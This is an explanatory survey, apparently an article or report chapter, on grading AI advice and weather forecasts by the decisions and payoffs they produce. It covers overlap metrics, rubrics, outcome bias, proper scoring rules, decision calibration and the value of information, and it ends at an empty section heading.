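# Evaluating AI advice by the decisions it leads people to make

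## Why advice with many good answers is hard to grade

Decision-focused evaluation grades advice by the decisions it leads to, or by the results of those decisions. Researchers have applied it to weather forecasts, medical risk scores, product recommendations and, more recently, AI systems' answers. The usual alternative, reference-based evaluation, grades an answer by how closely it resembles or agrees with an answer already accepted as good. This works well for a sum or a date, but advice is harder to grade this way because most requests for advice have many good answers, some of which look nothing alike.

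A couple asks whether to refinance their mortgage, which means replacing it with a cheaper one. The new loan would cut their payments by $120 a month, the fees are $4,800, and they expect to stay in the house for six years. Leaving aside interest on the fees and any change in the length of the loan, they would earn back the fees after 40 months and be $3,840 ahead after six years, so they should refinance. One adviser writes, "Refinance if you expect to stay past the break-even point, which is 40 months away." Another writes, "Yes, take the new loan, because six years is plenty of time to earn back the fees." The two answers have only three words in common, but either would lead the couple to refinance. A third adviser copies the first answer but adds a digit by mistake, putting the break-even point 140 months away. Because the couple expect to stay only 72 months, they keep the old loan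 and miss out on the $3,840.

### Four ways to grade the text

The simplest method counts shared words. BLEU, a score built for machine translation, averages the share of a text's single words and longer word sequences that also occur in a reference text. Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao report in *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) that it can work well for translation but matches human judgments poorly on other tasks, such as dialogue. A wrong answer can share more words with the reference than a sound one does. In the mortgage example, with the 40-month answer as the reference and only single words counted, the answer with the wrong figure matches on 14 of 15 words, while the other sound answer matches on 3 of 16. More references would help, but nobody can list all the good answers. Gkatzia points out in *Content Selection in Data-to-Text Systems* (2016) that experts who summarise the same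 data choose different words and even different events to mention.

Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026), in *RECOM*, tested a range of similarity scores on five language models' answers to 11,528 open-ended Reddit questions, using the replies people had posted as references (a median of 14 per question). As a baseline, they also scored each question's replies against an answer to a different question. On single-word BLEU, the real answers scored 21 to 23% and the mismatched ones averaged 16.6%, so an answer to the wrong question got roughly three quarters of the score. A measure that compares numerical representations of whole sentences separated real answers from mismatched ones much better, by about two standard deviations, but it put the five models within a tenth of a standard deviation of each other. BERTScore precision seemed to rank the models, but when the researchers controlled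 for answer length, the largest gap fell from 0.63 standard deviations to 0.09. The five models, all small, may really have been about equally good, since three larger models used as judges also barely separated them. In that case the scores missed little, but the results still give no reason to trust them for choosing between two advisers.

Agreement with an expert's answer is a stricter test than overlap. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) sets out the standard protocol, in which a language model receives the question, the reference and the candidate answer, and judges whether the candidate is correct with respect to the reference. A competent judge would mark 140 as contradicting 40, and would accept "take the new loan" as agreeing with the reference although the words differ. The protocol still measures agreement with one particular expert, so if a second expert would sensibly tell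 the couple to wait for lower rates, the judge marks that answer wrong.

*MORQA* (2025), a medical benchmark, shows that scoring answers against references can reverse experts' rankings. In a test on wound-care questions, the researchers held back one expert's answer and scored it as if a machine had written it, alongside answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Human experts rated the held-back answer higher, 0.975 against 0.863. The overlap scores BLEU and ROUGE put GPT-4o ahead, and so did a model judge, by 0.615 to 0.552. The judge was GPT-4o itself and may have favoured its own style, but that would not explain the overlap scores. References can still help judges. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that eleven open-source judges picked the better of two answers more accurately when shown a strong model's answer than when shown none. The problem arises when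 the reference limits how high an answer can score. Reiter argues in *NLG Evaluation* (2026) that if a machine may write better than the expert, it makes no sense to grade it by comparison with the expert's text.

A rubric replaces the reference answer with a list of explicit criteria. The idea comes from educational assessment, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes how it has spread through the evaluation and training of language models. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) is one of the largest public sets of rubrics. For it, 182 professionals wrote 1,100 questions in law and finance and 19,356 criteria for judging the answers. Each criterion is a true-or-false statement about the answer, with a weight between -10 and 10. Other experts accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid, but applying them was harder. When two experts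 graded the same answers, their agreement was 0.589 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and the better model judges did about as well.

A rubric can penalize the slipped digit. If the criterion "gives the break-even point as 40 months" has a weight of 10, the answer that gives 140 months loses ten points. But the answer that says six years is plenty also loses ten points, because it never gives a figure. A negative criterion for a wrong figure would distinguish the two answers, provided the rubric writer foresaw the mistake.

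Most rubrics have a deeper gap, which is that they allow more than one weighting of their criteria and so may not determine which answer is better. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two answers to the question of how to get to campus. One names two ways to travel and mentions the cost. The other picks a single option and uses fewer than a dozen words. If each of the first answer's two virtues has a weight of 0.35 and each of the second's has 0.15, the first answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, it loses by the same margin.

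Model judges tend to pick a winner even when the criteria conflict. Pan and colleagues gave six models 1,345 such conflicts, with exact scores on every criterion and an instruction to withhold a verdict, and the models still picked winners in 9 to 81% of them. Models that reason step by step almost never broke that instruction. But when one such model, GPT-6.1-sol, judged ordinary text under a rubric with no rule for trade-offs, it didn't state the premise behind its choice in 29.8% of 400 conflicts. This matters for advice because people weight the criteria differently.

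In preference grading, a person or a model sees two answers and picks one, without set criteria. Raters sometimes agree more on comparisons than on scores, according to Celikyilmaz and colleagues, but a comparison can't show whether both answers are bad. In a small check in *Fund2Persona* (2026), fifteen people with experience of finance or investing each judged ten pairs of answers giving personalised financial advice. A model judge chose the same answer as they did 78.7% of the time, where chance would give 50%. That is decent agreement about which text people like, but it doesn't measure whether they would be better off following the advice. Most readers would find the 40-month and 140-month answers equally good unless they did the division themselves.

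In *That's Nice . . . What Can You Do With It?*, Belz (2009) objected that researchers test automatic scores by their correlation with human ratings, but nobody tests the ratings. If the two disagree, researchers blame the automatic score. Belz called this a closed circle and argued that human ratings are a surrogate measure, like word overlap. The paper cites experiments in which readers rated one presentation higher but performed better with another.

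### From text to belief, decision and outcome

The couple want the advice to leave them better off financially, but it affects their finances only indirectly. The text changes what they believe about the loan, and that belief affects whether they sign. How much money they end up with depends on that decision and everything else that happens over six years.

An evaluator can take a measurement at any of these points. A computer can grade the text in a few seconds. Measuring belief requires asking real readers when they expect to break even, and their answers also depend on how carefully they read. Measuring the decision means waiting to see whether they sign, which detects advice that people understood and ignored, but also reflects other influences, such as a relative who talked them out of signing. Readers care about the outcome, but it takes six years to arrive and depends on house prices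 and jobs as much as on the advice. Each successive measurement is closer to what matters, but it takes more time and effort and is affected by more causes unrelated to the advice.

Medical imaging has a similar chain. Fryback and Thornbury (1991), in *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging*, arranged the evidence for a scan in levels, starting with the technical quality of the image and the accuracy of the diagnosis. The next levels are changes in the physician's thinking and then, as *Beyond Accuracy* explains, in treatment, the patient's health and society at large. Success at each level is necessary but not sufficient for success at the next. *Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology* criticizes most radiology research for staying on the bottom levels and assuming the rest, although better accuracy does not always leave patients better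 off.

For advice, even calling accuracy "necessary" looks too strong. Suppose the adviser had written 50 months instead of 40. The couple would believe a false figure but still refinance, because 50 is less than 72. A grade based on their decision would not penalize this error, though it would penalize the figure of 140. But the same error would lead another couple, who plan to move after 45 months, to turn down a refinance that would have saved them money. A grade based on decisions therefore depends on both the advice and who receives it, whereas a grade for accuracy depends only on the text.

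### Good decisions that end badly

Even if outcomes are what matter, how things turned out for the couple is a poor measure of the advice they received. Suppose they have a one-in-five chance of a job offer that makes them sell after 20 months. If they sell then, refinancing will have saved them $2,400 against fees of $4,800, a net loss of $2,400. Refinancing is still the right choice, because it gains them $2,592 on average. But one couple in five would lose money, and an evaluator who went by the result would, for that couple, prefer the adviser who got the arithmetic wrong.

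People readily make the mistake of judging a decision by its outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from -3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but kills 8% of patients. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and -0.05 when the man died, although the physician had known the same things in both versions. Across all the matched cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher after a success. The sample was tiny, and each student saw both versions, so some repeated their earlier rating. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people who saw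 one version each. The effect was larger, between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations, and appeared even among participants who said that outcomes should not count.

The same error can occur in data that looks objective. *Evaluating AI Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Helzner, 2026) gives the example of an insurer that must decide which claims to send for specialist review. If a claim that wasn't sent never becomes expensive, the records may label that decision correct even if it was a poor one and the insurer was lucky. A system's agreement with such labels therefore partly reflects luck.

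Outcomes do carry information in some circumstances, according to Baron and Hershey. An evaluator who does not know what the decision-maker knew can reasonably take a bad result as a hint of a bad decision. Results can also correct beliefs about the odds, but only over a series of similar decisions, just as drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck gradually reveals how many are red. In the mortgage example, the gain from refinancing varies between couples with a standard deviation of about $2,500, as large as the average gain, so one couple's result is weak evidence about the advice. The average over 100 couples has a standard error of about $250, and the difference between good advice and advice with the slipped digit is roughly ten times that, which is large enough to see clearly. This assumes that the couples all do as the advice implies and that their luck is independent. If a recession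 forces half of them to sell in the same year, their results provide much less information than 100 independent observations would.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation

Research on language generation distinguishes intrinsic evaluation, which assesses the text, from extrinsic evaluation, which assesses what happens when somebody uses it. The terms go back to a framework that Galliers and Spärck Jones (1993) set out in *Evaluating natural language processing systems*. A workshop report on a later talk by Spärck Jones, *Coherent Approaches to Evaluation*, quotes the definition from the book that followed, in which intrinsic criteria relate to a system's objective and extrinsic criteria to its function in the larger set-up around it. For a translation program, the quality of the translation is intrinsic, and the ease with which human editors can fix it is extrinsic. The distinction depends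 on what counts as the system. If the system includes both the program and the editors, the speed at which they produce finished translations is intrinsic, and the usefulness of those translations to the people who ordered them is extrinsic.

All four ways of grading the text are intrinsic. Surveys of the field regularly call extrinsic evaluation the most meaningful kind but report that it is seldom done, mostly because it is expensive. Celikyilmaz and colleagues mention a project that wrote personalised letters urging smokers to quit and counted how many did. Belz observes that the full expense recurs with every new system. *Neural Language Generation* (2020) adds that some texts have no clear function to test. That objection doesn't apply to advice, which exists to help somebody decide. *From Similarity to Consequences*, for example, grades short market reports by the trades that investors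 make after reading them. It is still an open question whether advice more generally can be graded by its consequences instead of its text, and how much that would cost.

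## From a decision problem to a score

To grade advice by its consequences, an evaluator first has to write down the decision problem. A decision problem consists of the actions a person can take, the states of the world they are unsure about, and a payoff for each action in each state. For the couple with the mortgage, the actions are to refinance or to keep the old loan, the state is how long they stay in the house, and the payoff is how much they gain or lose compared with keeping the old loan.

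Most of the theory concerns probability forecasts, a simple kind of advice in which the forecaster gives a probability for each state and the user chooses an action.

### Scoring a forecast in three steps

*Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) describes how to turn a decision problem into a score. The method starts with a cost c(a, y), which is the negative of the payoff from taking action a when the outcome is y. The Bayes act for a forecast F, written δ(F), is the action with the lowest expected cost if F is correct. The forecast's score is the cost of that action given the actual outcome, S(F, y) = c(δ(F), y), and a forecaster's grade is the average of S over many occasions.

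A fruit grower can protect an orchard from frost on any night at a cost C, and loses L if frost strikes when the orchard is unprotected. If the chance of frost is p, leaving the orchard unprotected costs pL on average, so the grower should protect it when p is above C/L, the cost-loss ratio, as Palmer and Richardson (2014) explain in *Decisions, decisions…!* If protection costs 20 and an unprotected frost costs 100, the grower protects the orchard whenever the forecast chance of frost is above 20%.

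Suppose the chance of frost is 30% on 50 of 100 nights and zero on the other 50, and 15 frosts occur. Forecaster A says 15% every night. Forecaster B says 60% on the risky nights and 0% on the rest. A grower who follows A never protects and loses 15 × 100 = 1,500. A grower who follows B protects on the 50 risky nights and pays 50 × 20 = 1,000. If protection costs 40 a night instead of 20, following A still costs 1,500, but following B costs 2,000.

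| Cost of protection per night | Total cost of following A | Total cost of following B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 20 | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| 40 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| 70 | 1,500 | 1,500 |

Forecaster B is better for growers whose protection costs less than 30, and forecaster A is better when it costs between 30 and 60. Above 60 the choice makes no difference, because neither forecaster ever gives a high enough chance of frost to justify protection.

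The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting frost as 1 and no frost as 0. Lower is better, so A's 0.1275 beats the other forecaster's 0.150. A grower with a protection cost of 20 who picked A for its better Brier score would pay an extra 500.

### Scores and the decisions behind them

A score is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting their true beliefs. Any score produced by the three steps is proper. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of frost is p. If they report p, the grower takes the action with the lowest expected cost given p. Any other report leads to an action whose expected cost, given p, is at least as high. Misreporting therefore can't improve the expected score, whatever the cost function.

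However, misreporting may do no harm. A forecaster who believes 30% but says 60% loses nothing with a grower who protects above 20%, because the grower protects either way. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) explain in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* that only the true belief optimises a strictly proper score, such as the Brier score.

Every proper scoring rule also corresponds to some decision problem. Given such a rule, we can define a problem in which the action is to name a probability and the loss is the resulting score. Because the rule is proper, the Bayes act for a forecast of p is to name p, so the three steps give back the original rule. Hardly anyone faces a decision of this kind, but Savage in 1971 and Schervish in 1989 connected scores for yes-or-no events to more realistic decisions.

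Savage's result is easiest to see from the lowest expected cost that a user can achieve when the chance of frost is t. For the grower with a protection cost of 20, this is 20 or 100t, whichever is smaller. On a graph, it climbs in a straight line until t reaches 0.2 and is flat from there on. Turning the graph upside down gives a convex function φ, and the score of a forecast x when the outcome is y is

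S(x, y) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x).

For this grower, the formula gives 20 for needless protection, 80 for an unprotected frost and 0 otherwise. Each number is the grower's cost beyond what a grower with perfect foresight would have paid. If φ(t) is t², the same formula gives (x − y)², which is the Brier score.

The grower's graph has a kink at 0.2, the probability at which the grower's decision changes. A smooth curve such as t² is in effect made of many tiny kinks, one for each possible cost-loss ratio. Its score is therefore a weighted mixture of the scores for users with each ratio, and the curvature of φ at a given ratio determines the weight for those users. Schervish proved a general version of this in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989). *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces the idea back to Shuford and colleagues in 1966.

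Since t² has the same curvature everywhere, the Brier score weights all cost-loss ratios equally. In the frost example, if growers' protection costs are spread evenly from 0 to 100, following A costs them on average 6.375 a night more than perfect foresight would, and following B costs them 7.50 more. Doubling these figures and dividing by the loss of 100 gives the two Brier scores, 0.1275 and 0.150.

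Other scores weight users differently. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It puts extra weight on cost-loss ratios near 0 and 1, so growers with very cheap protection count for more. They do better with B, and B has the better score, 0.397 to 0.423 (lower is better). Accuracy, the share of nights on which the forecast was on the right side of 50%, puts all the weight on a cost-loss ratio of one half. A is more accurate than B, 85% to 65%, although it gives the same forecast every night. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) reviewed papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, and fewer than 15% of papers used the Brier score.

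Anyone who chooses a score therefore makes assumptions about users' payoffs, intentionally or not. In *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss*, Taggart (2022) describes how Australia's Bureau of Meteorology chose a score for temperature forecasts for the general public. Anecdotal evidence suggested that people would prefer five errors of 1°C to four perfect forecasts and one error of 4°C. It also suggested that they would prefer an error of 9°C and a perfect forecast to errors of 8°C and 4°C. Average absolute error contradicts the first preference, and average squared error contradicts the second. The bureau chose Huber loss, which satisfies both because it grows quadratically for small errors but only linearly for large ones.

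The approach extends to decisions about how much to do. Suppose each unit of protection costs C, and each unit by which protection falls short costs L. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs, 2018) shows that the user should buy enough protection that the chance of falling short is C/L. If C/L is 0.1, that is enough for all but the worst 10% of cases.

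### Signals that are better for everyone

The grower loses less with A when protection costs 40, which is odd because A's forecasts contain no information about which nights are risky. B's forecasts separate the risky nights from the safe ones perfectly, and lead to a larger loss only because the grower takes the 60% at face value. A grower who kept records would learn that frost follows B's 60% forecasts only 30% of the time. If protection cost 40, this grower would stop protecting and lose 1,500, the same as with A. If it cost 20, they would keep protecting and still lose 500 less than with A.

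In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one signal is at least as good as another for every decision-maker who knows how the signals relate to the state. His answer depends on garbling. Signal Q is a garbling of signal P if somebody could produce Q from P by merging messages or adding random noise, without learning anything more about the state. A's forecasts are a garbling of B's, since anyone can replace B's figures with 15%.

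*Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) states Blackwell's theorem as follows: P is at least as good as Q in every decision problem if and only if Q is a garbling of P. The "if" direction is easy to prove, since a person who has P can garble it and act on the result, and so can't be worse off than with Q. The converse is much harder to prove, according to *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017).

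Many pairs of signals fail this test in both directions. Suppose an alarm sounds on 5 of the 100 nights, always correctly, but misses the other 10 frosts. If protection costs 20, a grower who uses the alarm pays 100 for protection and loses 1,000 to the missed frosts, for a total of 1,100, while using B's forecasts costs 1,000. If protection costs 40, using the alarm costs 1,200, while using B's forecasts costs 1,500 even if the grower reads them correctly. Each signal is better for some growers, so neither can be a garbling of the other. B's forecasts contain slightly more information in total, 0.17 bits a night against 0.15, but the grower whose protection costs 40 still does better with the alarm.

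The order leaves so many pairs unranked because one signal must be at least as useful as the other in every possible decision problem, including ones that nobody faces. *Weighted Garbling* (2024) calls this requirement "quite demanding". Narrowing the range of problems makes more pairs comparable. *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024) describes an order due to Lehmann that covers only problems in which higher actions suit higher states, as when sicker patients need larger doses.

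For forecasts of a yes-or-no event, an evaluator can plot each forecaster's excess cost at every cost-loss ratio. Dimitriadis and colleagues call this plot a Murphy curve, after the meteorologist Allan Murphy. If one forecaster's curve is never above the other's, that forecaster is at least as good for everyone who treats the forecast probabilities as correct. The curves for A and B cross at a ratio of 0.3.

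### Decision calibration

Users wouldn't need to keep records if they could trust forecasters to be calibrated, meaning that frost follows on 60% of the nights when the forecaster says 60%. A is calibrated and B is not. Users can treat a calibrated forecast's probabilities as correct, because no other way of turning those probabilities into actions would serve them better. On average, they also incur the cost they expect, a property that *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) calls "no surprises."

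Full calibration is hard when there are many possible outcomes. A program that identifies skin diseases gives a probability for each disease, and the amount of data needed to check every possible list of probabilities can grow exponentially with the number of diseases. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, proposed checking only what matters to a stated set of users. Forecasts are decision calibrated for a set of loss functions and decision rules if, for every combination of the two, the average loss computed from the forecasts equals the average loss incurred. When the rules are the Bayes acts for those loss functions, meaning that each rule picks the action with the lowest expected loss under the forecast, no user in the set could do better by using another's rule. If users choose among a limited number of actions, the amount of data needed is manageable.

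Raeth and Ludwig measure decision calibration by the cost gap, the difference between the expected and incurred cost of the Bayes act. A grower who trusts B and has a protection cost of 70 never protects, and expects to lose 50 × 0.6 × 100 = 3,000. The actual loss is 1,500, so the gap is also 1,500. At protection costs of 20 and 40, the gap is zero because the grower protects on every risky night and pays the same whether or not frost comes.

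A zero gap does not mean the forecasts served the user well. The grower with a protection cost of 40 paid 2,000 when doing nothing would have cost 1,500. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) calls the 500 lost by trusting the forecasts the calibration fixed decision loss. The mistake would show up under Zhao and colleagues' definition only if the set of users included someone like the grower at 70, whose rule is never to protect. Forecasts can also pass all of these tests and be nearly useless. A's cost gap, for example, is zero for every grower. For this reason, Raeth and Ludwig look at the incurred cost as well as the gap.

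### What advice is worth to someone who already knows something

Advice seldom comes as a probability, but the theory can treat any message as a signal. The value of information is the expected gain in payoff from having a signal and using it as well as possible. To calculate it, an evaluator compares the expected payoff of an ideal decision-maker who sees the signal with that of one who knows only how common each state is. If protection costs 20, the grower loses 1,500 without a signal and 1,000 with B's forecasts, so the forecasts are worth 500 over the 100 nights. If protection costs 40, they are worth nothing, because even the risky nights aren't risky enough to justify protection.

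Ziyang Guo, Jessica Hullman and their collaborators base their method for evaluating AI advice on this comparison. Their rational benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's payoff with the signal, and their rational baseline is the payoff without it. No real person with the same information can expect to beat the benchmark. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to people who can either follow an AI's recommendation or keep to their own judgment. In that setting, the baseline is the payoff from always following the AI or from never following it, whichever is higher.

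Suppose a person and an AI disagree about 100 cases. The AI is right in 60 and the person in 40, and the available information is enough to tell who is right in each case. Always following the AI gives the baseline of 60 correct decisions, and the benchmark is 100. Someone who follows the AI exactly 60 times, but often in the wrong cases, might get only 60 right. They relied on the AI to the right degree and still did no better than the baseline. In this framework, this is a loss from poor discrimination between cases, separate from any loss from relying on the AI too much or too little. The distinction matters because telling people how accurate the AI is might correct their overall reliance, but wouldn't help them pick the right cases.

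People who ask for advice usually know something already. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the marginal value of an AI's advice as the value of the advice and the person's own information together, minus the value of that information alone. If the grower can already see which nights are risky, B's forecasts have a marginal value of zero. The marginal value can also be larger than the value of the advice by itself. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that works like two hidden coin tosses, where the state is whether they match. A person who sees only one coin still faces even odds of a match, and needs to see the other to know the state.

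In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) infer what a person knows from the decisions they make without advice, because that knowledge is hard to write down. They then calculate how much an ideal decision-maker's payoff rises when it has the advice as well as those decisions. The method assumes that any information people use will show up in what they decide. But a yes-or-no decision can hide much of what a person knew, so the calculation may overstate what the advice adds by counting information the person already had.

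Guo and colleagues tested the method on 421 people, who each guessed the prices of 12 houses and revised their guesses after seeing an AI's predictions. They compared two AI models of nearly equal accuracy. One had access to two features of each house that the researchers had disguised so that people couldn't interpret them. The method calculated that this model's predictions could improve people's guesses about twice as much as the other's. It helped only slightly more, reducing the average error by 6.24 percentage points, compared with 5.96 for the other model. When the researchers also highlighted where the AI's predictions could add to people's guesses, the reductions were 6.94 and 5.31 points. The calculation correctly predicted which model would help more, but it was a poor guide to the size of the improvement.

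### Behavioural value

Behavioural value is the gain in real people's payoffs when they are given the signal. An evaluator can measure it by giving the signal to some people at random and comparing their payoffs with everyone else's. In Amin and colleagues' model, it equals the marginal value of the information minus a penalty for using the advice imperfectly, so advice does harm when the penalty exceeds the marginal value.

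One cause of the penalty is double counting. Suppose a grower sees a clear sky and correctly raises the chance of frost from 15% to 30%. A weather app also gives 30%, based on the same clear sky. If the grower mistakes this for independent evidence and applies Bayes' rule, their estimate rises to 51%. With protection costing 40 a night, they now protect on all 50 risky nights and spend 2,000. Without the app, they would have lost 1,500, so the forecasts have a behavioural value of −500 even though they are calibrated. Amin and colleagues show that double counting can make advice harmful even when the advice contains some new information.

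The opposite can also happen, because people don't make perfect use of what they know. The couple with the mortgage already have every figure they need to calculate the break-even point, so an ideal reasoner in their place would gain nothing from the adviser's answer. But if the couple would otherwise have kept the old loan, the answer is worth the whole average gain from refinancing.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) base their account of AI explanations on this point in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They treat an explanation as a garbling of the case and the AI's prediction, because a program computes it from those two things. An ideal decision-maker who has both gains nothing from the explanation, so it can only benefit people by helping them use information they already have.

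Under this account, an evaluator first calculates how much an ideal decision-maker could gain from all the information in the case. If that gain is close to zero, there is little point in testing explanations on that task. The evaluator then estimates how much of the gain people miss when they decide unaided, and runs an experiment to measure the behavioural value. The behavioural value usually can't exceed the ideal gain, but it can when people do worse on their own than they would by taking the same sensible action every time.

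Guo, Ustun and Hullman reanalysed two earlier experiments in this way. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Their unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the potential gain, and explanations raised their accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations could add almost nothing to what people already saw, and accuracy changed by −2 to 1 percentage points. The framework explains this difference, but only after the fact. In the hotel experiment, even highlighting random words raised accuracy by 7 points, so part of the benefit may have come from getting people to read more closely.

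### When the payoff or the state is missing

All these calculations need an explicit payoff and a state of the world that someone eventually observes. Explicit payoffs are rare even in weather forecasting. Raeth and Ludwig looked for published cost functions for weather-dependent decisions, found none, and made up plausible ones. Payoffs also have to be numbers on a single scale. Richardson writes in *Predictability and economic value* that the cost-loss model assumes users care only about their average long-run expense, and suggests replacing money with utility for those who want to avoid risk.

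An evaluator who doesn't know the payoff can consider many possible ones. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) suggests listing the decision problems a listener might face, weighting each by its likelihood, and adding up the payoffs. The evaluator then has to defend the weights. Guo and colleagues' papers offer a way to avoid weights by checking whether one signal performs better under every proper scoring rule. This is Blackwell's test in practice, and it often can't rank the signals.

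The evaluator may not know the state in every case, since a doctor who decides against a biopsy may never learn whether the patient had the disease. In Guo, Ustun and Hullman's example, "no biopsy" has a fixed payoff between those of a biopsy that finds disease and one that finds nothing, so the evaluator needs to know the state only for patients who had the biopsy. But if a new adviser recommends biopsies for patients who didn't have one, the records can't show what those biopsies would have found. Decision calibration helps a little because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, it lets a hospital estimate its losses without following up every patient. Someone must first have checked the calibration on patients with known outcomes.

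Free text is also hard to score, because the Bayes act is defined for a probability and prose may not contain one. One solution is to use a statistical model to turn the text into a prediction. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, Guo and colleagues used this method to value radiologists' written reports on chest X-rays. They trained a model to predict the results of two blood tests from each report, had an ideal decision-maker act on the predictions, and compared payoffs with and without the report. The reports added value to the predictions of five AI models, and vice versa. The result depends on how much the statistical model can extract from the text, and the payoff was a version of the Brier score, which may not reflect the consequences of treatment decisions for patients. But because the blood tests provided an observed state for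 every patient, the reports could be valued in the same way as forecasts.

Many requests for advice have no equivalent of the blood test. If someone asks whether to leave a steady job and start a business, the relevant state includes how both careers would go, and only one of them will happen. They may also be unsure how much income they would give up for independence. An evaluator can assume payoffs and probabilities and grade the advice by the choice it leads to, but the grade is only as good as the assumptions. Without those assumptions, the evaluator can't complete the first of the three steps and has to judge the advice itself.

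## Forecasts and risk models scored through an assumed decision rule

An evaluator can often grade forecasts by their consequences without asking anyone to make a decision. The three-step recipe from the previous section needs only a record of past forecasts, a record of what happened, and an assumed user who always takes the best action according to the forecast. It suits weather forecasts particularly well because a grower's actions don't affect whether frost occurs, so an evaluator can use one archive to score forecasts for growers with any crops and any costs.

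### Quality and value

In *What Is a Good Forecast?* (1993), the meteorologist Allan Murphy gave the reason for scoring forecasts by the decisions they lead to. He separated three things people mean by "good". A forecast is consistent if it matches the forecaster's own judgment. Its quality is how well it matches what happened, and its value is how much it improves its users' decisions. Quality depends only on the forecasts and the weather, but value also depends on the users' options and costs, and on what they would have done without the forecast. For example, an accurate frost warning has no value to a grower who has already picked the fruit.

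Relative economic value puts value on a common scale. The evaluator compares the user's expense with the forecast with that of a user who knows only how often frost occurs and that of a user who knows exactly when it will come. Then

V = (E_climate − E_forecast) / (E_climate − E_perfect).

A forecast with a value of 1 is as useful as perfect foresight, and one with a value of 0 is no more useful than knowing the climate. For the grower whose protection costs 20 a night, forecaster B's forecasts save 500 and perfect foresight would save 1,200, so the forecasts have a value of 500/1,200, or 0.42. The same forecasts have a value of −0.56 for a grower who pays 40 a night and takes them at face value.

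A plot of V against the cost-loss ratio shows which users a forecast helps. For a plain yes-or-no warning, value peaks when the ratio equals the frequency of the event, because a user with that ratio has the least idea what to do without a warning. At that point V equals the share of frosts with a warning minus the share of frost-free nights with a false alarm. Users with ratios far from that frequency can do worse with the warning than without it, because its issuer chose one threshold for everybody. Probabilities let each user act at their own threshold. In *Skill and relative economic value of the ECMWF ensemble prediction system* (2000), Richardson found that probabilities from an ensemble (a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions) were worth more to users than a single forecast from the same model.

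### Two weather models, three decisions

Relative economic value covers only yes-or-no decisions with the grower's simple costs. Raeth and Ludwig used more varied decisions to compare two weather models with similar standard scores. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' IFS ensemble solves the equations of the atmosphere, while ArchesWeatherGen is a machine-learning model trained on past weather. Each supplied 50 forecasts at a time for dates in 2021, up to 15 days ahead. The main standard score was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the whole spread of forecast temperatures with the temperature that occurred. ArchesWeatherGen scored slightly worse than IFS for temperature at 7 and 10 days.

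In the frost task, plants die at or below a threshold temperature, and damage tapers off over the three degrees above it. Raeth and Ludwig varied the threshold from −4 to 4°C to represent hardier and more delicate crops. They also varied how much a missed frost costs compared with needless protection. At 15 days ahead, using Arches instead of IFS would have lowered costs by up to 15% for growers of hardy crops but raised them by up to 11% for growers of delicate crops. A second task, on heat protection, used thresholds from 30 to 38°C. At 10 days ahead and high thresholds, Arches would have cut costs by up to 9%, and it did better around the Mediterranean than in central Europe.

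The CRPS can hide such differences because it adds up the Brier score for the question "will it be colder than this?" over every possible temperature. Two models can therefore get the same CRPS even if one is better at −4°C and the other is better at 4°C. These differences don't cancel for a grower, whose costs depend on the forecasts around one temperature. Raeth and Ludwig found no steady bias at the lead times with the largest differences. Such a bias could have produced the same pattern, since a model that runs too cold suits users who fear a missed frost. The differences also persisted when a missed frost and a false alarm cost the same.

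In the third task, a wind farm operator promises one of ten amounts of power, or switches the turbines off, and pays a penalty for any shortfall. The two models led to nearly the same costs. Raeth and Ludwig suggest this is because the operator's choice depends on the whole range of wind speeds and errors cost about the same across that range, so the task scores forecasts much as the CRPS does. At long lead times the forecasts are also so uncertain that switching off is often the best action, and an operator who switches off pays the same whichever model they used.

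The percentages need some caution because each is the largest difference across a grid of hypothetical users, and because the researchers checked the two models against different weather records. They used the European centre's own analysis for IFS and a historical reconstruction called ERA5 for Arches. Near a sharp threshold, a small disagreement between the records can decide whether a night counts as frost, so part of the difference in costs may come from the records rather than the forecasts.

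### Dividing scarce supplies between places

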